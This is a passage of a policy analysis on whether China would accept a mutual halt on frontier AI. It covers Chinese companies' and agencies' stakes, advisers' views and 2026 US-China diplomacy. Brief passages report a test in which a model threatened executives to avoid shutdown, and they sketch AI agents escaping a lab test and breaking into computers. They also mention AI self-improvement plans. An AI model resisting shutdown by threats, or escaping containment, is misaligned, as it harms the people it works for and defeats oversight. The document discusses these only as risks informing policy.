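Some Chinese experts think that being second in AI does little harm. iXBT's *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров* (2026) reports that Chan, the Brookings specialist, described this view in February 2026. He said Americans tend to see a winner-take-all contest, whereas Beijing assumes that even if the United States got there first, Chinese industry would soon catch up, as it did with smartphones and electric cars. At a conference in January, the computer scientist Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared AI to the internet, which began in America before China caught up and led in consumer apps such as WeChat.

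Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute, similarly wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, that leading Chinese companies can often match or overtake a key technology within one or two generations of models. In a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says China's path to general-purpose AI depends mainly on applications, while America bets on breakthroughs in the models.

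On this view, a halt would bring China little benefit. If a seven-month lag only means that Chinese factories and hospitals get each improvement seven months late, a halt would spare China that delay at most, and China would have to restrain its companies and perhaps admit inspectors. In the payoff example, a government that held this view would see little to fear in a mutual race except the chance of catastrophe.

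The evidence on distillation weakens the argument. Chinese carmakers could buy a foreign car and take it apart, but an American AI company can keep its best model on its own computers and sell only a weaker one. If about half of Chinese developers' progress in catching up came from American models, their past speed is a poor guide to what they could do without access to those models.

### If a lead became permanent

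Recursive self-improvement poses a larger problem for the fast follower, because a better AI model, unlike a better phone, might design its successor. Suppose AI systems doing AI research made the American frontier advance five times as fast, at 70 points a year on Epoch's index. If China stayed exactly seven months behind, it would trail by about 41 points instead of 8. GPT-5.5 scores only about 32 points higher than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

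To make a wide lead permanent, the leader would also have to stop the follower from catching up, for example by keeping its best models secret or using them to win a decisive military advantage. Shortages of chips and electricity might slow the leader before it got that far. Di thinks AI may keep getting closer to the breakthrough that Americans hope for without ever reaching it. Yu accepts that AI is moving towards "self-evolution" but, contrary to the American view, thinks faster improvement helps Chinese companies catch up.

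A Chinese leader who agreed with Yu would have little reason to give anything up for a halt. One who expected self-improvement to favour whoever was ahead would have a strong reason to want one soon, while the gap was still a matter of months. But the same fear could also persuade that leader to spend everything on overtaking first, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. (Both predictions are inferences, since neither Di nor Yu was discussing a halt.)

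## Who in China would gain or lose from a halt

Some Chinese organisations would lose their main business in a halt, others would barely be affected and a few would benefit. None of the companies or ministries discussed here appears to have taken a public position on a binding halt. The likely positions described below are therefore inferences from how they earn money, what they are responsible for and what their leaders have said about AI.

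### Companies that build frontier models

Six companies do most of China's frontier work, and they differ in how much else they have to sell.

| Company | Where its money comes from | What it could fall back on |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Hong Kong shareholders since January 2026 | Little apart from its GLM models |
| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba | Subscriptions and paid access to its Kimi models |
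| DeepSeek | Founded by a hedge fund, High-Flyer | Cheap access to its existing models |
| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Private investors and advertising | Douyin, TikTok and other apps |
| Tencent | Hong Kong shareholders | Games and the WeChat app |

Zhipu, which was spun off from a Tsinghua University research group in 2019 (Tech Buzz China), probably has the most to lose. In January 2026 it raised $560 million by listing in Hong Kong, and MiniMax, another model developer, raised $620 million, Egypt Independent reported. In September Zhipu said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a further $5 billion on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. A halt would leave its shareholders with an ageing product. It would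 also embarrass some officials, because Beijing has fast-tracked stock listings for AI and chip companies (GDN Online). Technology executives and investors were already warning that Chinese AI firms looked overvalued, Shen (2026) reported from a conference in Shenzhen.

Most of these companies say openly that they want artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In January, Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted a summit called AGI-Next, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Alibaba is an exception, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the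 goal was superintelligence able to improve itself.

Several Chinese companies now include recursive self-improvement in their work plans. In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage route to it. In the first stage, an AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed. It then starts to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. In the last stage, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI. The researchers gave no timetable and called for verified test environments before any update goes into use. Earlier that year, MiniMax researchers described a model that ran training experiments and learned from the results. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs.

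The September paper argues that self-improvement could cut both labour and computing costs, so it may appeal especially to companies that are short of chips. A halt on self-improvement would therefore block what some Chinese developers see as their way round the shortage. The point at which the ban began would also be hard to define, because the first stage of self-improvement is close to ordinary automated engineering.

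In Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu was the only company from mainland China among the first 16 to sign a set of voluntary safety commitments. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. No outside body enforces the commitments.

### Chip makers and companies that use models

Huawei leads China's effort to replace Nvidia. In July it showed its Atlas 950 system, which links thousands of its Ascend processors into one cluster, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run entirely on Ascend clusters, according to The Standard's *China's Xi to outline AI diplomacy vision at key Shanghai forum*. Two smaller chip designers, Biren and MetaX, were also expected to release new clusters.

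A halt to training would reduce demand for Huawei's AI chips, though companies would still need chips to run existing models. The terms of a deal could matter more to Huawei than the halt. A register of large clusters would show foreigners roughly how many working chips it can make. And if Washington lifted its export controls in return for Chinese restraint, Huawei would have to compete with Nvidia for customers it now gets partly because the controls restrict Nvidia's sales. Zhipu or DeepSeek might welcome that bargain, so China's AI companies would probably not lobby together.

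Companies that mainly use models have less to fear from a halt. In November Yao argued that the lasting advantage in AI lies in products rather than models, according to OhmyNews' *과학자를 위해 깔린 레드카펫, AI 버블시대 중국의 질문* (2026). An assistant in WeChat that draws on a user's schedule, friends and habits could compete without the world's best model. If he is right, Tencent could do well during a halt. But in January he had said that a Chinese company was highly likely to lead the world in AI within three to five years, GDN Online reported. A company that believes this has a reason to keep developing more advanced models.

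Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2023 that developing one foundation model after another was a tremendous waste of social resources. Baidu already had its own model, so he may also have wanted fewer competitors.

### "AI Plus", growth and jobs

China's government has tied much of its economic policy to spreading AI through the rest of the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme, which aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Those targets measure how widely people use AI, so officials could still meet them under a halt that stopped training but left existing models on sale.

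The planning ministry (the National Development and Reform Commission) and the industry ministry therefore have less at stake in the next frontier model than a company like Zhipu does. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wrote in March that China excels at going "from 1 to N", meaning using existing inventions at large scale, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). At a heavy-equipment factory in Shandong, for example, a model cut the time needed to design production processes from weeks to under 72 hours, according to Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), who surveyed the industry for the Party journal *Qiushi* and a state research institute.

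These ministries would still have reasons to object. They may expect later models to do work that today's cannot. Building data centres also counts towards growth, and the government set an annual growth target of around 5% from 2023 to 2025 while the property market was slumping. Researchers at Tencent have argued that investment accounts for much of the growth linked to AI, more than higher productivity does. A halt that made companies cancel data centres would reduce this investment-led growth first. However, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) puts AI-related spending at less than 1% of GDP.

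Analysts disagree about whether the state also has its own goal of building AGI. China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues that AGI is becoming a critical objective of state technology planning, and traces the idea to a 2017 government plan. A contributor to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project, suggests otherwise, noting that the published account of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. A halt would mean giving up a national goal if China Brief is right, but otherwise planners could treat it mostly as a problem for a few companies.

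A halt would do little to protect jobs, which are a growing worry in China. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says the gains from technical progress do not trickle down to employment. Other economists want stronger unemployment insurance and pensions. Scott Singer, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, argues that rapid adoption could speed up social unrest. Miao is less worried and compares AI with earlier machines that took over dirty and dangerous work. The threat to jobs over the next few years comes largely from the spread of existing models, which the "AI Plus" programme encourages. Slowing that programme would therefore protect workers more than stopping a training run would.

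### The regulator, state security and the army

A halt would give the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, more work and probably more power. Its system relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Its core rules on generative AI, which it issued with six other agencies in July 2023, cover services for the public and exempt research that companies have not released. A halt would therefore require officials to control laboratory work that these rules exempt. An April draft had required training data and output to be true and accurate, but the agencies softened the rules while Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT.

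The Ministry of State Security would want control over AI at home and would distrust foreign supervision of it. In September its minister, Chen Yixin, warned that foreign forces could use deepfakes to destabilise Chinese society and that AI could make espionage and cyberattacks cheaper, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'*. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A mutual halt would prevent their successors but leave the Americans with those two. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that he also called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. An official who sees AI that way would find it hard to recommend letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

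The army has said little about frontier models in public. In March its spokesman at the annual parliamentary meetings listed "intelligentization", the military use of AI, among the aims of a 1.94 trillion yuan defence budget. Officers might accept a cap that exempted the smaller models used in drones and targeting, but they would probably oppose inspection of any computing cluster used for military work, for the same reason they keep missile sites secret.

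### Local governments

Provinces and cities compete to attract AI companies, often with tax breaks and public investment. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region with little AI industry, declared that the region "cannot be absent" from the field. The city of Beijing has much more at stake. Its core AI industry was worth 450 billion yuan in 2025, over a third of the national total, according to Guo and colleagues.

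China also has 42 computing clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each. If a halt took the form of a cap on training compute, it could have almost no effect on the smaller ones. If each chip does 100 trillion useful calculations a second, a cluster of 10,000 does 10¹⁸ a second and would need about three years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Local officials could keep renting it out for training smaller models and running finished ones, though a freeze on all training would hurt them more.

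Some central officials already think the provinces have built too much. In July 2025 Xi asked a national meeting whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that duplicate projects could leave "a tangle of bad debts". In November 2026 Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of the financial regulator, said that AI investment worldwide was too concentrated and was raising borrowing costs for traditional industries, according to The Standard's *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says*. These officials might welcome slower construction, but they want money to go to better projects, and none of them called for weaker models.

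### How Beijing would decide

A decision on a halt would almost certainly go to Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, because a halt would affect relations with Washington, the economy and the armed forces. Xi also chairs the commissions that oversee foreign policy, cyberspace and the military. The Foreign Ministry would probably negotiate, while other ministries commented on drafts. The standing committee of the national legislature would then have to ratify any treaty, but it is unlikely to reject one that the Party leadership has approved.

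The Party publishes short summaries of Politburo study sessions but not the arguments. Outsiders do not know whether the leadership has ever discussed a mutual halt, who briefs Xi on the most advanced models, or whether the army could block inspections. Premier Li Qiang, who runs the State Council, warned a business conference in Dalian of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. His warning shows that the fear has reached the top of government, but it is poor evidence of what he would give up to reduce the danger, since he called for faster regulation.

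### What happened to Ant and Didi

If China's leadership agreed to a halt, Chinese companies could do little to resist. In October 2020, Jack Ma publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ant Group, the payments and lending company he co-founded, was about to raise at least $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Regulators then made Ant restructure, and by 2023 it valued itself at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of the valuation investors had been ready to accept in 2020.

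The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Within days, China's cyberspace regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange the following year and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. In July 2021 the government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry. The tutoring ban is closer to a halt on frontier AI than the action against Didi is, because it prohibited the companies' main business.

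These cases show that the Party can impose huge losses on technology companies and their shareholders. They are much weaker evidence that it would do so if that meant falling behind the United States. Ant's main competitor in payments was Tencent, and Didi had bought Uber's Chinese business in 2016, so other Chinese companies could pick up most of the customers that Ant and Didi lost. The measures also increased the state's control over finance and data, whereas a mutual halt might require Beijing to share control with foreigners.

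Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the Party tends to tighten control of technology when it feels strong and to use technology for growth when it feels vulnerable. The crackdowns on Ant and Didi fit this pattern. They followed China's quick economic recovery from the first wave of COVID-19, and officials softened their tone in 2022 as growth weakened. Today the signals conflict, because DeepSeek's success has restored confidence in Chinese AI while the economy remains weak. Like China's record on nuclear test bans, the pattern suggests that Beijing would restrain its AI companies more readily after they had caught up.

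In September 2025, China's cyberspace regulator told large technology companies there to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. This hurt companies that were already short of computing power and behind their American rivals. Beijing seems to have accepted the harm because it expected more orders for Chinese chip makers and less dependence on America later. The same reasoning might make a halt appealing if it gave Huawei time to improve its chips, but not if it froze China's position permanently.

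### What the advisers say

Chinese experts disagree about whether AI needs slowing, and some have more access to leaders than others. The table covers only what is publicly known, so it may omit private advice.

| Expert | Position | Known access |
|---|---|---|
| Gao Wen | Director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen | Sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI; briefed the Politburo in 2018 |
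| Zheng Nanning | Computer-vision researcher | Briefed the Politburo in April 2025 |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua policy scholar | Heads a national expert committee on AI governance |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's AI college and Turing Award winner | Received a public letter of praise from Xi in 2024 |
| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | No direct access to top leaders publicly known |
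| Sun Weimin | Chief engineer of the cyberspace regulator | Works inside the agency that would enforce many AI rules |

Zeng makes the clearest case for slowing down. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with a People's Daily commentator, he distinguishes AGI, which he regards as a useful tool, from superintelligence, which he thinks could become conscious and pursue its own aims. Developers now train models on human ratings of their answers, and he expects this method to fail once a system surpasses its raters. He hopes such a system could develop empathy and moral intuition on its own. Until then, he thinks it is "better to slow down a bit", and he says countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He does not propose a cap or inspections. The newspaper added that the views were not necessarily its own, so although the interview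 shows that state media will print the argument, it is not evidence that the leadership accepts it.

Other Chinese scientists have signed international warnings. Zeng and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yao helped convene a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, which issued a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. He has spoken of "existential risks" from large language models, citing a test in which a model threatened company executives to avoid being shut down.

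Yao, Xue and Zeng also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which serves as the country's AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). (MIRI, an American research institute, favours a halt and compiled the statements to show that China might cooperate.) The association is a network of existing institutes that mostly represents China abroad, and it has no known power to stop a company from training a model. Not all its members want a slower pace, since they include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose researchers helped write the September paper on self-improvement.

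The Party sceptics whom Fu describes mostly worry about hype rather than catastrophe. Sun says large models are overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people generalise from isolated successes. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed AGI programme, thinks the excitement over large models has pushed aside basic research. Fu says leaders increasingly listen to such concerns, and Xi's question to the provinces supports him. But sceptics who think large models achieve little have no strong reason to fear them. In the payoff example, they would see both a smaller prize in the race and a smaller chance of catastrophe. They might not oppose a halt, but they would be unlikely to push hard for one.

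At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), Gao argued that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. "Development is paramount," he said, according to the South China Morning Post, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Gao has an interest of his own, because his laboratory runs large computing clusters and trains models. Xue, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious and warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set.

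The only systems Gao would restrict are those that could go beyond their original design limits or independently rewrite their own goals. Zeng and Yao would presumably agree, so a ban on such systems may have wider support among Chinese advisers than any other limit. But Gao's wording, like China's definition of an autonomous weapon, might restrict very little. For example, Zhipu could say that a "fully self-training system" improves its skills while engineers still set its goals.

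## China's response to the slowdown calls of 2026

Advisers such as Gao do not speak for the Chinese government, and no official has set out its position on a halt in one place. The best evidence is what its spokesmen, newspapers and standards bodies published between September and November 2026, and what Xi told Trump. Much of it was a reply to Amodei's September essay, in which he called for both slower development and tighter controls on China.

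### Amodei's terms

Amodei published the essay on Saturday 12 September. The last of its three proposed steps is for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could gain that time without sacrificing the American lead.

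To protect the lead, he backed restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted better protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. The next day he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

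The plan makes sense from the American side, because if democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, anything that widens the lead gives them more time. But the controls would apply whether or not China agreed to anything, so they are a poor way to win its agreement.

The payoff example from the beginning shows why. A mutual race gives the laggard a payoff of −10 − 1,000p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a halt that freezes the laggard in second place gives it −20, and chip controls lower that by x.

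- If the controls apply either way, racing gives −10 − x − 1,000p and halting gives −20 − x. The x cancels out, so the laggard prefers the halt only when p is above 1%, exactly as it would without controls.
- If a deal would lift the controls, halting gives −20. The laggard then prefers the halt when p is above (10 − x)/1,000. Once x is more than 10, it prefers the halt at any p, even zero.

(The cancellation would not be exact in practice, because chip controls probably hurt more during a race than during a halt, when companies need fewer chips for training.)

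In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Under his proposal, the United States would give up throttling in return for pacing. The threat could work only if Beijing believed that Washington would drop it once China agreed.

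So far Washington has tightened the controls but has not slowed AI development. On 16 November, two weeks before Amodei's second essay, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers.

In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci says Amodei's essay also mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The precedent does not suit Amodei's terms very well, because the agreements of 1972 accepted rough equality between the two sides. Falcucci objects more to the tone. He thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate when it is called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" in the invitation. The terms probably matter more than the wording, since Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the INF Treaty with it four years later.

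### The replies of September

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had responded by 15 September. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. He was criticising the executives' motives and manner. The quoted statement does not contain a refusal to slow down, although some news reports presented it as one.

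The state-owned English-language newspaper China Daily argued in an editorial of 14 September that American curbs on chips had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the restrictions were now moving to software. It called Altman and Musk's backing of Amodei a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

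The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the Party's main newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei wanted to shut China out of global AI governance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. This is unfair to his third step, which would at least try to include Beijing, but it has more merit as a criticism of the order of his steps, since companies in democratic countries would probably agree on limits before anyone consulted China.

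The charge of self-interest also has some basis. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. American critics who want more caution than he does also have doubts. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence while trying to lead other companies towards better practices. But Altman and Musk run rival companies, and their public support for Amodei does not prove that the three planned anything together.

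Both editorials used the dangers of advanced AI as a reason to include China. The Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily said that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the safety talks they were planning. Neither editorial said whether China would slow down if it were included.

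In a September warning about deepfakes, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, presented AI as a threat to the Party's own rule, according to a second-hand account in Chiang Rai Times' *China's Spy Chief*. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) likewise describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to keep the Party in control.

This fear gives Beijing a strong reason to regulate AI but a weaker one to halt it. Existing models can already produce convincing fake news, and a halt would leave them in use. A minister who worries about American models may also want better Chinese ones to defend against them. (Chen did not discuss a halt, so this is an inference.)

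### The safety framework of 14 September

On the day of the China Daily editorial, China published an updated AI safety governance framework. An official body that sets cybersecurity standards wrote it under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. The framework says AI is showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", one of the two dangers that had persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown. It adds that the possibility of technology developing faster than people can anticipate or control "demands attention and vigilance".

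A call for attention and vigilance is much weaker than a limit. The earlier editions of the framework, from 2024 and 2025, were guidance. They listed risks and recommended ways to reduce them, but set no penalty for companies that ignored them. The 2025 edition already listed loss of human control as a risk, so the new edition develops an existing concern.

Guidance can become compulsory in China if the government turns it into a law, a regulation or a mandatory national standard, or if regulators expect companies to follow it before they approve a product. In 2024, for example, the cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for generative AI services. They were not formally binding, but companies had to take them seriously because regulators used them in deciding which models could launch.

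Neither route would easily cover recursive self-improvement, because it would happen inside the laboratory, before a company sought approval to offer a model to the public. Zhipu could work on its "fully self-training system" for months before it needed any approval.

The framework shows that Chinese officials can describe the danger without adopting Amodei's remedy. It would also give Chinese and American negotiators a shared term to start from.

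### The talks and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also led to a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, so AI was one subject in a much larger negotiation.

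At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, CBS News reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's one-page statement gave few details. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use its ambiguous term "super intelligence" for AI.

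An incident channel could be useful if, for example, AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese computers. Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and say which systems were affected, and the two sides could work together to stop the agents. Neither country would have to slow down, disclose its computing clusters or admit inspectors.

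The channel would work only if governments were willing to use it, and disputes between the United States and China have interrupted contact before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. A government whose own AI caused the accident might also prefer to hide its role, as Soviet officials did for years after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

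The United States and China had tried an official dialogue on AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese delegation discussed risks there but also complained about American technology restrictions, so Beijing's habit of raising the two subjects together predates Amodei's essay.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs. China's account was less specific. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

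| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI risks | Agreement on "some joint guardrails" | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military decisions | Agreement that humans should stay involved | AI in general should remain under human control |
| Chips | Trump told Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years | No mention in the official record of the meeting |

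The accounts are compatible, because "guardrails" could mean either a limit on training or the incident channel that the two sides had already agreed on in September. Trump probably didn't mean a limit on training, since he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders a day earlier that the United States opposed international regulation of AI.

Xi's phrase had appeared in his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The initiative also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' development of AI. His words in Shenzhen therefore fit a position Beijing has held for three years and are weak evidence of a concession to Trump.

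Bessent's claim would matter more if China confirmed it. In Lima in 2024, Xi and Biden agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise about military decisions in general could also cover drones and targeting systems. But staying "involved" might only require an officer to approve a list of targets that an AI had chosen. Without an agreed text, neither government could accuse the other of breaking the promise.

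The chip dispute seems to have had little effect on the meeting. China's official account promised greater cooperation on AI and, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out, did not mention chips. Beijing had reasons to keep the mood friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best option. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing regards him as a check on harder-line voices in Washington.

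Trump may be less able to deliver a bargain than he was in September. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that this had made it harder for Trump to keep his promises. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party journal *Qiushi* printed an unusually stark warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The term usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve themselves. Some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", which need not involve self-improvement, but the warning about human survival is serious on either translation.

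Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls *Qiushi*'s warning of human extinction the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The Party's Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials across the country read it to learn which ideas have approval. Its editors would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership considered the subject absurd.

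The article is not necessarily policy. *Qiushi* publishes more than one opinion, including Yu Xiaohui's much calmer view that faster improvement helps Chinese companies catch up, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. The timing is probably not significant either, because *Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of each month.

The article does not call for a slowdown, and a reader who accepted its warning could support a halt, stricter testing or more money for Chinese safety research. In terms of the payoff example, the warning suggests that some people close to the leadership might think p is higher than the tiny values at which a laggard prefers to race.

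### What China offers instead

China's own proposals are mostly about who gets to use AI and who writes its rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, Xi promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could be based in Shanghai. It would help set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Washington had already rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

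An organisation that sets rules could in principle limit training. Xi's published case for the organisation rested on cooperation and shared benefits. It would also give China a part in writing the rules from the start, which China lacks in Amodei's plan. But a body in Shanghai could not run a halt without the United States, because American companies have most of the computing power and the best models.

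China's offer also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the Global Times feature *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) present Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of China's contribution to global governance. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which they say makes it the largest open-source model in the world.

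Such a model is much easier to download than to run. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fills 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a user would need about 20 chips just to hold the model. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would reduce this to about 10, still more than many universities in poor countries can afford. Many users would have to pay a company for access, and Chinese companies would be glad to provide it.

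Even so, wider access to AI is popular. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China can present itself as sharing AI while the United States restricts it. A halt would undermine that image if governments in Africa or Asia saw it as two rich powers deciding when everyone else's progress should stop.

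Open release also makes a halt harder to enforce. Once a company has published a model's parameters, no government can recall every copy, and other developers can keep training it. A treaty could let existing open models stay in use while banning the release of more capable ones, but Beijing would then have to limit a policy it presents as generous. China's offer is therefore compatible with rules on how people use AI but hard to reconcile with a halt on making AI more capable.

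### Three readings of China's position

The first reading is that Beijing would reject any halt. Gao's statement that "development is paramount" supports this, as do the "AI Plus" targets and the lack of any official call to slow down. On this view, complaints about American motives give Beijing a convenient way to refuse without appearing reckless.

Others think Beijing objects to American terms and might accept different ones. The main complaints in both editorials were about exclusion and monopoly. The framework and the *Qiushi* article treat the danger as serious, and Salib's prediction about permanent second place assumes that China might agree to better terms.

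Beijing might also see American fear of AI as a way to get chips. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and Chinese diplomats brought up technology restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024. Washington might consider access to chips too large a concession, especially if ChinaTalk is right that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China.

These readings lead to different predictions, all of which are inferences:

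| What Washington does | If China rejects any halt | If China rejects American terms | If China mainly wants chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers an equal cap on training but keeps its chip controls | Refuses, or agrees only to vague principles | Negotiates over the level of the cap and who runs the agreement | Asks for chips before discussing the cap |
| Offers to lift chip controls in return for a cap | Tries to get the chips without the cap | Still asks for an equal say and room to catch up | Accepts if it gets enough chips |
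| Tightens chip controls again | Keeps talking about risks, which costs it little | Keeps talking about risks but protests about the controls | Suspends the AI talks until the controls change |

The events of November were a small test of the last row. Washington tightened its controls on the 16th, and on the 19th China still promised more cooperation on AI. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and analysts watched for new Chinese restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which American industry needs. Beijing seems to use minerals rather than AI safety to pressure Washington over chips. In 2025 it had also told large Chinese companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had made for them, which would be odd if its main goal were to get foreign chips. But Xi wanted a friendly summit, and one meeting is not much evidence.

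The second reading fits the public statements best, but Beijing has complained of unfairness before without saying what it would accept. For years it has called three-way nuclear arms control talks unfair, even though an equal cap on deployed warheads would barely limit its forces. It could likewise be objecting to American terms for a halt after deciding to refuse any terms.

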